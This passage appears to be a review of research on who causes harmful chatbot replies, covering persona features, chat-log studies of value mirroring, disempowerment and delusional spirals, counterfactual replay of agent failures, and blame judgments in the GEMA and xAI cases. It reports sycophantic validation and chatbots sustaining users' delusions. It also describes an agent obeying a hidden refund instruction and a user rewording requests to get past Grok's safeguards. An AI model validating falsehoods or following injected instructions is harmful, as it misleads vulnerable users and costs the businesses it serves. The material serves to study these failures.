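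A coin-flip test provides evidence against treating the model as a purely neutral simulator. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message in which a user promised to flip a coin, then give the model a dice problem if it came up heads or ask it to plan a mass poisoning if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it tended to favor the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave both outcomes about equal probability. A model with its own goals could produce this result, but so could a model simulating a story in which events tend to favor the assistant, or one whose simulation of other speakers picks up the assistant's traits.

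The assistant also seems to have a special place among the model's roles. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke down the activations of the small model Gemma 3 4B into separate features. Features that produce assistant-like behavior stayed partly active when the model played an assigned persona. In the middle and late layers, they were absent when it wrote about characters in a story. The researchers found only seven such features in those layers, so the contrast is based on little data.

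They also found that strong emotion from a user could switch the ordinary assistant into the immersive state it uses for role-play. This happened immediately in Gemma and gradually in Llama 3.1 8B, which fits the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in therapy-like conversations.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) had Llama 3.1 70B play 22 characters and asked each whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. For distinctive characters such as the pirate, the answer could be predicted well from how much more likely the model was to produce the text as that character than as the assistant. The paper also tested 23 characters, including the assistant, as the baseline for this comparison. The assistant was among the three baselines that best predicted the answers for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. The model may therefore compare text with its default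 character even while playing another, although the evidence is correlational.

If the assistant's features remain active during role-play, a habit that persists across users and personas may carry over from the assistant's training rather than come from a hidden agent. This seemed to happen when safety-trained models played unconvincing villains. However, the model may not acquire every habit by selecting an existing character. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), training on stories about people gave the assistant arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees after an unrelated cue, that are unlikely to belong to any existing character.

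### Why a mechanism does not identify who caused the behavior

Suppose the umbrella author writes that the shop is their last hope, and the assistant urges them to borrow money for it. A developer finds that the reply has a low projection on the Assistant Axis and that capping removes the advice. This is good evidence that the model's position on the axis contributed to the advice, but it does not show what put the model there. Possible causes include the author's despair, the operator's instruction to keep founders motivated, a stored note, and the assistant's effusive replies earlier in the conversation.

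The success of capping does not show that the model had drifted. Lu and colleagues set the floor at roughly the average projection of ordinary assistant replies, so many ordinary replies fall below it. Capping raises their projections too, and might remove bad advice that had nothing to do with drift.

To find the source of the drop, the developer has to change the input and measure again. Suppose this model's normal range starts at 10 and the harmful reply had a projection of 4. If removing the author's despair raises the projection to 9 and removing the operator's instruction raises it only to 5, the despair had the larger effect in this conversation. But if another model stayed within its own normal range on the same text, the drop would also depend on how strongly the original model reacts to despair.

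## Records of real conversations

Lu and colleagues measured persona drift with simulated users, and most of the other experiments used messages that researchers had written. Chat logs record what people typed for their own reasons, sometimes over hundreds of messages. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared people with simulated users who talked to the same models about the same subjects, and scored how readily each agreed with the assistant and validated it. About 90% of the people got the lowest score, 1 out of 10. People averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41, so simulations may exaggerate how easily a conversation turns into mutual agreement.

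*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes two public collections of conversation logs. WildChat contains a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models but has less information about the users. Other researchers ask people to donate their logs, and AI companies analyze their own traffic.

In logged conversations, users rather than researchers choose the model, the subject and when to stop, and each choice can create a misleading pattern. Suppose half of all conversations are about business and half about poetry. Users mention efficiency in 50% of the business conversations and 10% of the poetry ones. Within each subject, the assistant mentions it at the same rate as users do, whether or not the user in that conversation mentions it. Across all the conversations, the assistant will mention efficiency 43%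 of the time when the user does and 24% of the time when the user does not, entirely because of the difference in subject.

Records of conversations can also mislead because users choose when to stop. Suppose an assistant contradicts its user in one reply out of ten, and every user leaves at the first contradiction. Any conversation that reaches 30 replies will then have no contradictions in the first 29, so the assistant will look far more agreeable in long conversations than it is.

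Researchers can reduce such problems by comparing similar conversations. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) examined whether users write more after an assistant asks a curious question. It paired each curious question with another question from the same model family on the same broad topic, matching the two as closely as possible on the user's earlier messages, the assistant's verbosity and the question's position in the conversation. The paper acknowledges that unrecorded differences may remain. Health, for example, includes both a sore knee and a frightening diagnosis.

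### Matching the user's words

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) tested whether models pick up the writing style of the person they are answering. Each of 16 Gemma and Llama models took over one side of recorded dialogues between people from the sixth turn on, while the other speaker's lines stayed unchanged. The dialogues came from movie scripts, radio interviews and a collection of everyday conversations for English learners.

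For message length, the researchers measured similarity with this formula, where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the reply and of the message before it:

similarity = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

A 30-word reply to a 10-word message scores 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. The comparison also covered vocabulary, proper nouns, and common function words such as pronouns and articles.

Models usually matched the previous message better than a random line from the same collection did. That is weak evidence of adaptation, because any reply on the same subject would share some words. The better comparison is with the human's original reply to the same message. Models matched the other speaker more closely than the human's reply did in 62.5% of model-dataset combinations for length and 79.2% for vocabulary.

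The largest Llama base model used fewer quantifiers, such as "some", than people did, whether or not the previous speaker had just used one. Most of the lines it answered had no quantifiers, so leaving them out usually counted as a match. This made the model seem to match people's use of quantifiers too closely.

Post-trained models generally mirrored the other speaker less than base models did, although they repeated proper nouns more. How much a model mirrors therefore depends partly on its own disposition, which training can change. Because the other speaker's lines were fixed, the experiment could not measure whether people also adapt to models.

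A follow-up, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), used WildChat conversations in eight languages and found that users adapt to models, though less than the models adapt to them and at about the rate seen between people. *Mind the Style* (2026) deliberately varied a chatbot's style and found a weaker effect. Users adapted in only some features and did not clearly match the chatbot's message length, overall style or positive vocabulary. The study's navigation task was brief, so longer conversations may change people more. But WildChat users chose their own subjects, which may explain some of their convergence.

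### Repeating the user's values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, looked for matches in values instead of style. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from eight days in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply required judgment, not just facts.

A value here is any consideration about what is good or desirable that appears to influence a reply, such as clarity or harm prevention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the conversations and listed the assistant's values, including those implied by its replies. To protect users' privacy, it listed only the values they had stated. It also classified how the assistant treated the user's values, from strong support to strong resistance. In a check by human reviewers, 98.8% of the extracted values fit the conversation.

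*Value mirroring* occurs when the same value appears on both sides. Among conversations in which the user stated a value, its frequency depended on the assistant's response:

| Assistant's response to the user's values | Conversations with mirroring |
|---|---|
| Strong or mild support | 20.1% |
| Reframing (accepting the concern but offering another perspective) | 15.3% |
| Mild resistance | 9.2% |
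| Strong resistance | 1.2% |

Mirroring is rarer under strong resistance partly because the researchers defined that category as promoting opposing values or refusing a request. The mirroring rate for reframing is more informative because it shows that Claude didn't always give in when it repeated a person's value. It could still steer them toward a different view.

Mirroring is also not necessarily sycophancy, and Huang and colleagues leave that question open. Authenticity was the value users stated most often. The published figures imply that Claude expressed it in about 43% of the conversations where the user did, and in under 5% of the others. But the users who mentioned it were most often asking for marketing copy, fiction or job application materials. Someone who asks for an authentic cover letter is describing the letter, so an assistant that writes one is following an instruction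 without adopting an opinion. The analysis also did not record whether the user or Claude expressed a value first.

### Values that appear when the assistant resists

Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of the conversations. Those users disproportionately expressed values such as rule-breaking and moral nihilism, and Claude answered with ethical boundaries and harm prevention. Claude also stated its own values openly more often when it resisted or reframed the user's values than when it went along with them.

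Conversations in which the model resists the user are better evidence of a disposition than those in which it supports the user. When a user asks for clarity and gets it, the request could explain the reply. But when a user argues for breaking rules and the model responds by talking about preventing harm, that idea must come from the model or from an operator's instructions, because the user didn't supply it. Tests that ask a model to play a villain rely on the same logic, since they call for behavior the model would not otherwise show.

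A refusal is also a response to a particular user. Most of the strong resistance came when people tried to get harmful, explicit or unethical content, and a model may express harm prevention only when a request looks dangerous. If so, the refusals reveal a disposition that applies only under narrow conditions, and they may be little help in predicting how the model would treat the umbrella author's savings. The user's stated value also doesn't determine what Claude will do. Creative freedom was among the values Claude was likely to resist and also among those it was likely to support strongly, presumably because people invoke it for very different projects.

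Resistance rates are also hard to compare between models, because people use different models for different work:

| Strong resistance to the user's values | Mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations in the sample | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Opus seems to resist more than three times as often as either of the other models overall, but it resisted least on both academic papers and fiction, which its users requested more often. Creative writing provoked resistance in every model. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remained more "values-laden" when they compared similar tasks. That holds for strong support in creative writing (58.7%, against 40.2% and 37.2% for the others) but not for strong resistance.

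### Users who ask for validation or a verdict

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied conversations that could disempower people. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment, from none to severe.

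| Type of potential | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms delusional beliefs or makes up information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in several areas of life |

The sample contained 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because rating a mild case as moderate still counts as agreement.

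Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two types was rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. The average over all conversations therefore greatly understates the rate in conversations about relationships.

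Users usually took an active part in these exchanges. In a typical case of reality distortion, the user sought validation, the assistant gave it, and the user built further claims on it. The assistant agreed inappropriately much more often than it invented claims. In cases of value judgment distortion, nearly all users asked for a moral verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they rarely disputed the answer.

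The second pattern follows partly from the definitions. A conversation can hardly score high on value judgment distortion unless the user delegates judgments to the assistant, so the high proportion of users who did is unsurprising. Reality distortion depends on what the assistant does, so the users' role in it is an empirical finding. But these descriptions cover only conversations already rated moderate or severe. Measuring the assistant's disposition would require all the conversations in which users sought validation, including those in which Claude declined to give it.

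In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential. Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice or judgment in a way that conflicted with their values, probably because the signs of this included expressions of regret.

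The ratings do not show that a disempowering reply pleased users more than a better one would have, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who want validation may also give higher ratings in general.

In a controlled test, Sharma and colleagues examined whether a *preference model*, which developers use to score replies during training, favors disempowering replies as users appear to. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and used the preference model to select the best reply to each. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so the preference model neither favored nor penalized such replies.

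Disempowerment potential also rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may not explain the rise, because it continued gradually for months and signs of vulnerability among users increased as well. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide. A change in topics cannot fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. The researchers do not attribute the trend to any single cause.

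### Comparing replies to users in a similar state

Another approach is to estimate how often an assistant gives each kind of reply when the user is in a particular state. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Chatbots Accommodate* for GPT-4.1 and two companion services, Character.AI and Replika, using about 47,000 turns of conversation. They sorted users' messages into five states, such as internal distress or asking for help, and the replies into seven types.

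When users expressed internal distress, the estimated probability of practical help was 25 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 than for Character.AI and 30 points higher than for Replika. Replika more often asked questions and offered warmth. But researchers had recruited the 110 GPT-4.1 users to chat once a week, while users of the other services chose which of their conversations to donate. Many Character.AI users had also designed the character they were talking to. The researchers therefore describe the gaps as differences between datasets and settings, not as properties of the services alone.

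The comparison over time avoids this problem because it follows the same people using the same model. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions, so it may have had less to ask. The participants may also have changed how they described their distress, in ways that five broad categories would not capture.

### Conversations that became delusional

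The user's influence and the model's are hardest to separate when a user and a chatbot come to share a delusion. The Human Line Project, a support organization for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, has documented almost 300 such cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). That paper simulated a perfectly rational user and found that a sycophantic chatbot could lead the user into false certainty, even if it stated only true facts and chose the ones that fit the user's suspicion. Because the paper used a simulation, conversation logs are needed to find out what happens between real people and chatbots.

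For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained chat logs from 19 people through an online survey, the Human Line Project and referrals from journalists. They left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions, which left 391,562 messages. Where the model was known, most messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. Common themes were that the chatbot was conscious and that the user had made a scientific breakthrough.

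A language model labeled each message for 28 features, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of human readers. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages. Romantic interest from either side also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Neither result establishes a cause, because a romantic role-play would contain clusters of such messages from both sides, and people who enjoy the role-play may stay longer.

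### A model of mutual influence

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, also analyzed the order of messages in nearly the same set of logs. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. We cannot tell from these totals who led whom, because a chatbot could have the higher share just by repeating a user's ideas after the user had dropped them.

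The researchers therefore estimated four influences: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and each one's on its own later messages. For a user's message, the model is:

log odds of endorsing a delusion = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

Here *α* is the user's starting level, *z*₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and *z*₂ is that of the user's own. Each *β* sets how strongly the accumulated influence counts. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. Before each new message, every *z* changes as follows:

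new *z* = e^(−*λ*) × (old *z* + number of new delusional messages from the source)

An influence fades at the decay rate *λ*, halving every ln 2 / *λ* turns. If delusional messages arrive faster than their influence fades, the influence builds up. The table's columns for the next and third messages show the effect of one delusional message, in log odds, calculated from the estimated *β* and *λ*. The last column is the average influence over all the messages in the logs.

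| Influence | *β* | Half-life in turns | On the next message | On the third message | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user multiplies the odds that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion by about 3.5. A delusional message from the chatbot multiplies the odds that the user's next message does so by about 1.7. The user's influence fades faster, and by the third message it is weaker than the chatbot's. Comparing the *β* values alone would exaggerate the difference, because the statistical model applies a full turn of decay before an influence reaches the next message.

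The averages also depend on how often each side sent delusional messages. Added up over all later turns, one such message from a user contributes about 1.6 to the chatbot's log odds, while one from a chatbot contributes about 0.9 to the user's. Chatbots still have the higher average influence in the table, largely because they sent more than twice as many of these messages. The uncertainty intervals for the three smaller averages overlap, so their order is uncertain.

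The chatbots' influence on themselves was clearly the largest on average. Mehta and colleagues infer that users tend to set off a delusion and that the chatbot then sustains it by staying consistent with its own earlier replies. This is plausible, since a chatbot rereads its own messages before every reply. But a stored note or a standing instruction to play a mystical character would also make its messages resemble one another. Replacing the chatbot's earlier delusional replies and rerunning the conversation would help separate these causes.

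To test whether influence ran both ways, the researchers refitted the model without the chatbot's effect on the user. The fit became much worse. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data, fell from −128,698.67 to −130,192.91. Twice the difference is about 2,988, far above the 16.3 needed for significance at the 0.001 level with three fewer parameters.

The test shows that the chatbot's earlier messages help predict the user's next one, even when the model already accounts for the user's own earlier messages. This is evidence for influence but not proof, because a shared subject or labeling errors could have the same effect. According to human readers, the labels missed about a fifth of the users' delusional messages. If a chatbot echoed one of the missed messages, its reply would contain information about the user's state that the user's own labels lacked. The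 reply would then help predict the user's next message without having changed the user's mind.

How these 19 people entered the study also limits its conclusions. They had severe episodes, and they or people close to them gave their logs to researchers studying harm from chatbots. The results therefore cannot show how common such spirals are, how strongly a chatbot influences an ordinary user, or whether these users would have become delusional without one. Conversations in which a chatbot talked someone out of a similar belief, or a skeptical user quit after the first grand claim, had little chance of entering the sample. Estimating how often chatbots make such beliefs worse would require choosing users by what they said at the start and following them whether or not they recovered.

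## Assigning responsibility for a single incident

After a harmful conversation, the user's family, the developer or a court may want to know what caused one particular reply. They cannot learn this from a variance share, because it describes the spread of many scores, and a single reply has no spread. The model's share would also leave out any harmful tendency common to all the models tested.

Roughly, something causes an event if the event would have been less likely without it. Counterfactual replay can therefore estimate how much each party's contribution raised the chance of harm.

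### Rerunning the conversation

Suppose the umbrella author writes that the shop is their last hope and asks how to pay for it, and the assistant urges them to borrow against their home. An investigator restores everything the model received, including the system prompt and any stored notes, and generates the reply 100 times. The investigator then replaces the author's message with a neutral request for the same task, such as "What are the options for financing this shop?" Finally, the investigator restores the original message and gives the same input to another model.

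| Author's message | Model | Harmful replies in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Actual | 60 |
| Neutral | Actual | 45 |
| Actual | Another | 5 |

The *excess fraction* is the proportion of the harm rate that disappears when one factor changes:

excess fraction = (rate with the actual factor − rate with its replacement) / rate with the actual factor

The fraction is (60 − 45) / 60, or 25%, for the author's wording and (60 − 5) / 60, or about 92%, for the choice of model. These add up to 117% because some harmful replies appear only when this particular model receives a desperate message. Changing either one would prevent those replies, so they count toward both fractions. If every harmful reply required both the desperate message and this model, each fraction would be 100%.

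An investigator who wants shares that add up needs a fourth condition, in which the other model receives the neutral request. Suppose that produces 3 harmful replies. The author's wording then adds 15 harmful replies with the actual model and 2 with the other one, an average of 8.5. The choice of model adds 55 with the author's wording and 42 with the neutral wording, an average of 48.5. These averages add up to the full difference of 57 between the first and fourth conditions, with 15% going to the wording and 85% to the model. This method of averaging is called the Shapley value. By convention, it evenly splits the 13 extra replies that come from combining the author's wording with the actual model, so the split does not show which party contributed more to them.

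With only 100 reruns per condition, chance also affects these estimates. The 95% interval is about 2% to 43% for the wording's excess fraction and about 80% to 97% for the model's.

Even with unlimited reruns, 25% would be only the lowest possible value for the probability that the wording caused this particular reply. The neutral request avoided harm in 55 of 100 runs, so it might have prevented as many as 55 of the 60 harmful replies while causing harm in runs that had been harmless. The counts alone don't determine which random draws would have turned out differently, so the probability could be anywhere from 25% to 92%.

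### Choosing the neutral request and the other model

Each fraction depends on what the investigator substitutes for the original. If the neutral request also asked about the risks of borrowing, the harmful reply might appear in only 10 of 100 reruns, and the wording's excess fraction would rise to 83%. But that version adds a question the user never asked, so it changes the task as well as the tone. If the investigator instead compared the message with no message at all, there would be no reply, and the fraction would be 100% for any user and any chatbot.

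The other model matters just as much. If it gave the harmful advice in 50 of 100 reruns, the excess fraction for the choice of model would fall from 92% to 17%. If it did so in 75, the fraction would be −25%, even though the assistant under investigation had not changed. Comparing the two models therefore measures only whether one did worse than the other. A better test of whether the developer could have prevented the harm is to compare the model with the same model plus a safeguard that the developer could have added.

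The investigator can test the operator's part in the same way. Suppose deleting the coaching app's instruction to keep founders motivated reduces the harmful replies from 60 to 20. The instruction's excess fraction is then 67%, which an analysis that compared only the user with the model would have missed.

In a long conversation, the user and the model influence each other throughout, so an investigator must also choose where to start the rerun. Rerunning only the last reply treats the model's earlier encouragement as fixed input and leaves it out of the model's fraction. Rerunning from the beginning includes that encouragement but requires a simulated user to answer the new replies.

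### Replaying the failures of AI agents

Most published work on replay concerns *agents*, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, sends the money and writes a polite confirmation. The damage happens when the agent sends the money, but that step only carries out a decision it had already made.

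People and models often pick the wrong step when they read a transcript to find what caused a failure. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failures by teams of agents, the best method found the decisive step only about 14% of the time from the logs alone. Newer models may do better, and choosing between a user and a model is easier than choosing among dozens of steps. But the underlying problem remains, because a transcript doesn't show what would have happened if the user or the model had acted differently.

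Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how such a reading can mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through the responses of online services, but 84.6% of the test tasks that they could classify delivered the attack that way. The high share among successful attacks therefore mostly reflects the benchmark's design, and is little evidence that those responses are a weak point. Chat logs can mislead in the same way. If most harmful conversations involve distressed users, the investigator also needs to know what share of harmless ones do.

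Shah's method resamples one step at a time, lets the agent continue from there, and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. The method therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome significantly. In a chat, this would be the last reply at which the conversation could still have gone differently.

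Shah tested the method only on artificial systems with known causes. In one system, the failure occurred only when two steps went wrong together. The Shapley calculation gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step about 0. The total was 0.909, close to the correct value of 0.91. This confirms the arithmetic, but not that the method is accurate on real incidents.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) corrected individual steps in real failures by agents solving math, programming and research problems. They report that this turned 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) into successes. They could run the result only for the 201 programming repairs, and relied on predicted outcomes for the other 354. They also call a step responsible if any one of three suggested replacements rescues the task. An unusually good late step can rescue a task that an earlier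 mistake had spoiled, so a successful repair shows where someone could have prevented the failure, which may not be where it began.

A replay must also restore the original situation accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. Reruns can therefore agree with one another without matching the original. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final scores were the same in every case, so it does not show how often replays of real agents go wrong.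 For a chat, the saved state could be missing a stored note or an older version of the system prompt.

The investigator must also preserve who said what. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Attributing the same text to a different speaker can therefore change the outcome.

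### From cause to responsibility

A replay can show that several parties contributed to a harmful reply, but people can cause harm without being responsible for it. A customer who asks for directions is a cause of the wrong directions that follow. Responsibility usually also depends on what each party could foresee, what it could control and what it owed to others:

| | What it asks | In the umbrella case |
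|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Did this party's act make the harm more likely? | The author's wording, the operator's instruction and the choice of model all did |
| Foreseeability | Could the party have expected harm of this kind? | The developer could if its tests had shown it; the author probably did not know that sounding desperate changes the advice |
| Control | Could the party have prevented it? | The developer could retrain the model and the operator could edit its instruction; the author could reword the message but had no reason to |
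| Duty | Did the party owe someone care? | This depends on law and morality, for example on whether an app that gives financial advice must meet an adviser's standards |

Replay measures the first of these directly and can provide evidence about the next two, but it can't show what the developer owed the author. If the developer ran the same test before release and saw 60 harmful replies in 100, it could have foreseen the harm. If an available safeguard would have cut that number to 5, the developer had some control.

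American negligence law makes similar distinctions. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), it generally requires a duty, a breach of that duty, a factual cause, a close enough connection to the injury, and damage. Under the usual "but for" test, an act is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Foreseeability helps determine whether the connection is close enough.

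### How people divide cause and blame

People also separate cause from blame when they judge cases themselves. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read short stories in which an AI system broke into bank accounts after an exchange with a user. Participants rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100. They also rated how well each party could foresee the outcome and how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

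In one experiment, with about 160 participants, the researchers varied who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the means:

| Who decided | Causal role of user and AI | Blame for user and AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 82 and 62 | 87 and 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the means | 51 and 80 | 50 and 74 |
| The AI chose both | 48 and 78 | 49 and 73 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the outcome about equally unlikely without the user (24) and without the AI (22), but they blamed the user far more. An excess fraction would therefore not have predicted whom they blamed, even if it had matched their beliefs about what would have happened. When the AI chose everything, participants still gave the user about half of the possible blame, although the user had only interacted with it.

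People also judge the same act differently depending on who does it. In another experiment, the AI gave the order to hack and the human carried it out. The human received 87 points of blame, compared with 47 for an AI that followed the same order from a human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer to refuse.

Adding a developer to the story lowered the ratings of the user but left those of the AI largely unchanged. The drop was largest when the user had asked only for money and the developer had skipped its safety tests, even though the user in that version had also left the system unsupervised. When the user ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests, participants considered the user and the developer about equally causal. They blamed the user more but thought the developer better able to foresee the harm.

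How a story describes the AI can affect blame as much as who else is in the story. When the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted, blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. A lawyer who describes an assistant as a system of several parts may therefore make its user seem less responsible.

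A court cannot assign any blame to the AI, because it is not a legal person. A November 2026 mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues tested who gets that blame instead. Each of 199 American participants judged two of four accidental harms: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a bad weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. They first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer, the company that provided it. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one.

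The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear fault and asked for a new division. Three participants had started from the same figures for the manuscript case and revised them differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original division, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
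| Third participant's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved all of the AI's fault to the deployer. The second scaled the other parties' shares up proportionally to total 100%. The third gave the deployer a smaller share than before, and gave the victim and the user larger shares than scaling would have produced.

Nguyen and colleagues call a transfer of blame to the victim or user "blame leakage". If the deployer should absorb everything, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault (73%). If scaling up is the fair standard, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The rates differ so much because the two standards rest on different views of whether a deployer is responsible for its system.

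Leakage can cost the victim money. For a loss of $100,000, a court that deducts the victim's share would award $90,000 to a victim with 10% of the fault and $75,000 to one with 25%. The researchers suggest letting victims collect the whole award from either the deployer or the user, if that party failed to take reasonable care. This would help when the user can't pay, but the court would still deduct the victim's larger share.

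The participants' reasons support separating cause from responsibility. The researchers took the parties who had caused harm unintentionally and ranked them by whether they had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. With the AI removed, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. Parties with identical answers on obligation and capacity received similar shares only 37% of the time, so the ranking predicts who gets more fault better than it predicts how much. The participants judged alone from short summaries, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate.

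### A German court on simple prompts

A German court has ruled on whether a chatbot's user or its operator is responsible for the chatbot's output. GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs because their prompts had produced them. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court I rejected this argument and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to pay damages.

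The court based its decision on who controlled the output. As Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court accepted that control could pass from the operator to a user who "provoked" an output, but held that simple prompts did not transfer it. OpenAI had chosen the training data, including the lyrics, and was responsible for the model's design. The court concluded that the models significantly influenced the outputs and generated their specific content.

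According to the official text of the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers used simple prompts. They asked for the lyrics of a song by its title, or for its chorus, and then for the first and second verses. To show that a user can provoke lyrics, OpenAI submitted 13 riddles whose answers, joined together, formed lines from two of the songs. One riddle asked for another word for "without breath" and another asked for 6 times 6. The court discussed the riddles when deciding whether the models had memorized the lyrics, and found the riddles far removed from GEMA's short questions.

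If the prompts were replayed with a model that had never seen the songs, the model could still solve the riddles and print the same words, because the riddles contain the information. It could not reproduce a chorus from the song's title alone. The choice of model would therefore have an excess fraction near zero for the riddles and near 100% for the request by title. The user is a "but for" cause in both cases, since nothing would have appeared without a prompt. The court accordingly gave weight to who controlled the content as well as to who set the process in motion.

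GEMA's lawyers also steered the chatbot in some of their tests by setting up custom versions as experts that know all song lyrics and can reproduce them completely. Rerunning the questions without that instruction would have shown whether it affected the answers. Such reruns can become harder with time. OpenAI, for example, had withdrawn GPT-4, one of the two models at issue, from the German chatbot more than six months before the judgment.

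The judgment is not final. In September 2026, the case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Legal scholars disagree about the ruling. Lecture slides by Förster (2026) cite one who finds it convincing at its core and another, Peukert, who objects that the court artificially split a single event running from prompt to output. Peukert also argues that the output has no fixed form before the model generates it. If the higher court agreed with Peukert, the user's part in producing the output might carry more weight. In July 2026, the Regional Court extended its approach to music when it held the song generator Suno liable for its outputs as well as its training, as The Freelance reports in *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

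### xAI as plaintiff and defendant

Simple requests for lyrics are an easy case in one respect, because the users did nothing to defeat a safeguard. In July 2026, xAI sued a user in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used its chatbot Grok to make illegal sexual images. The company alleges that he opened accounts under false names and, when Grok refused his requests, kept altering them to get around its safeguards. He faces separate criminal charges. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced.

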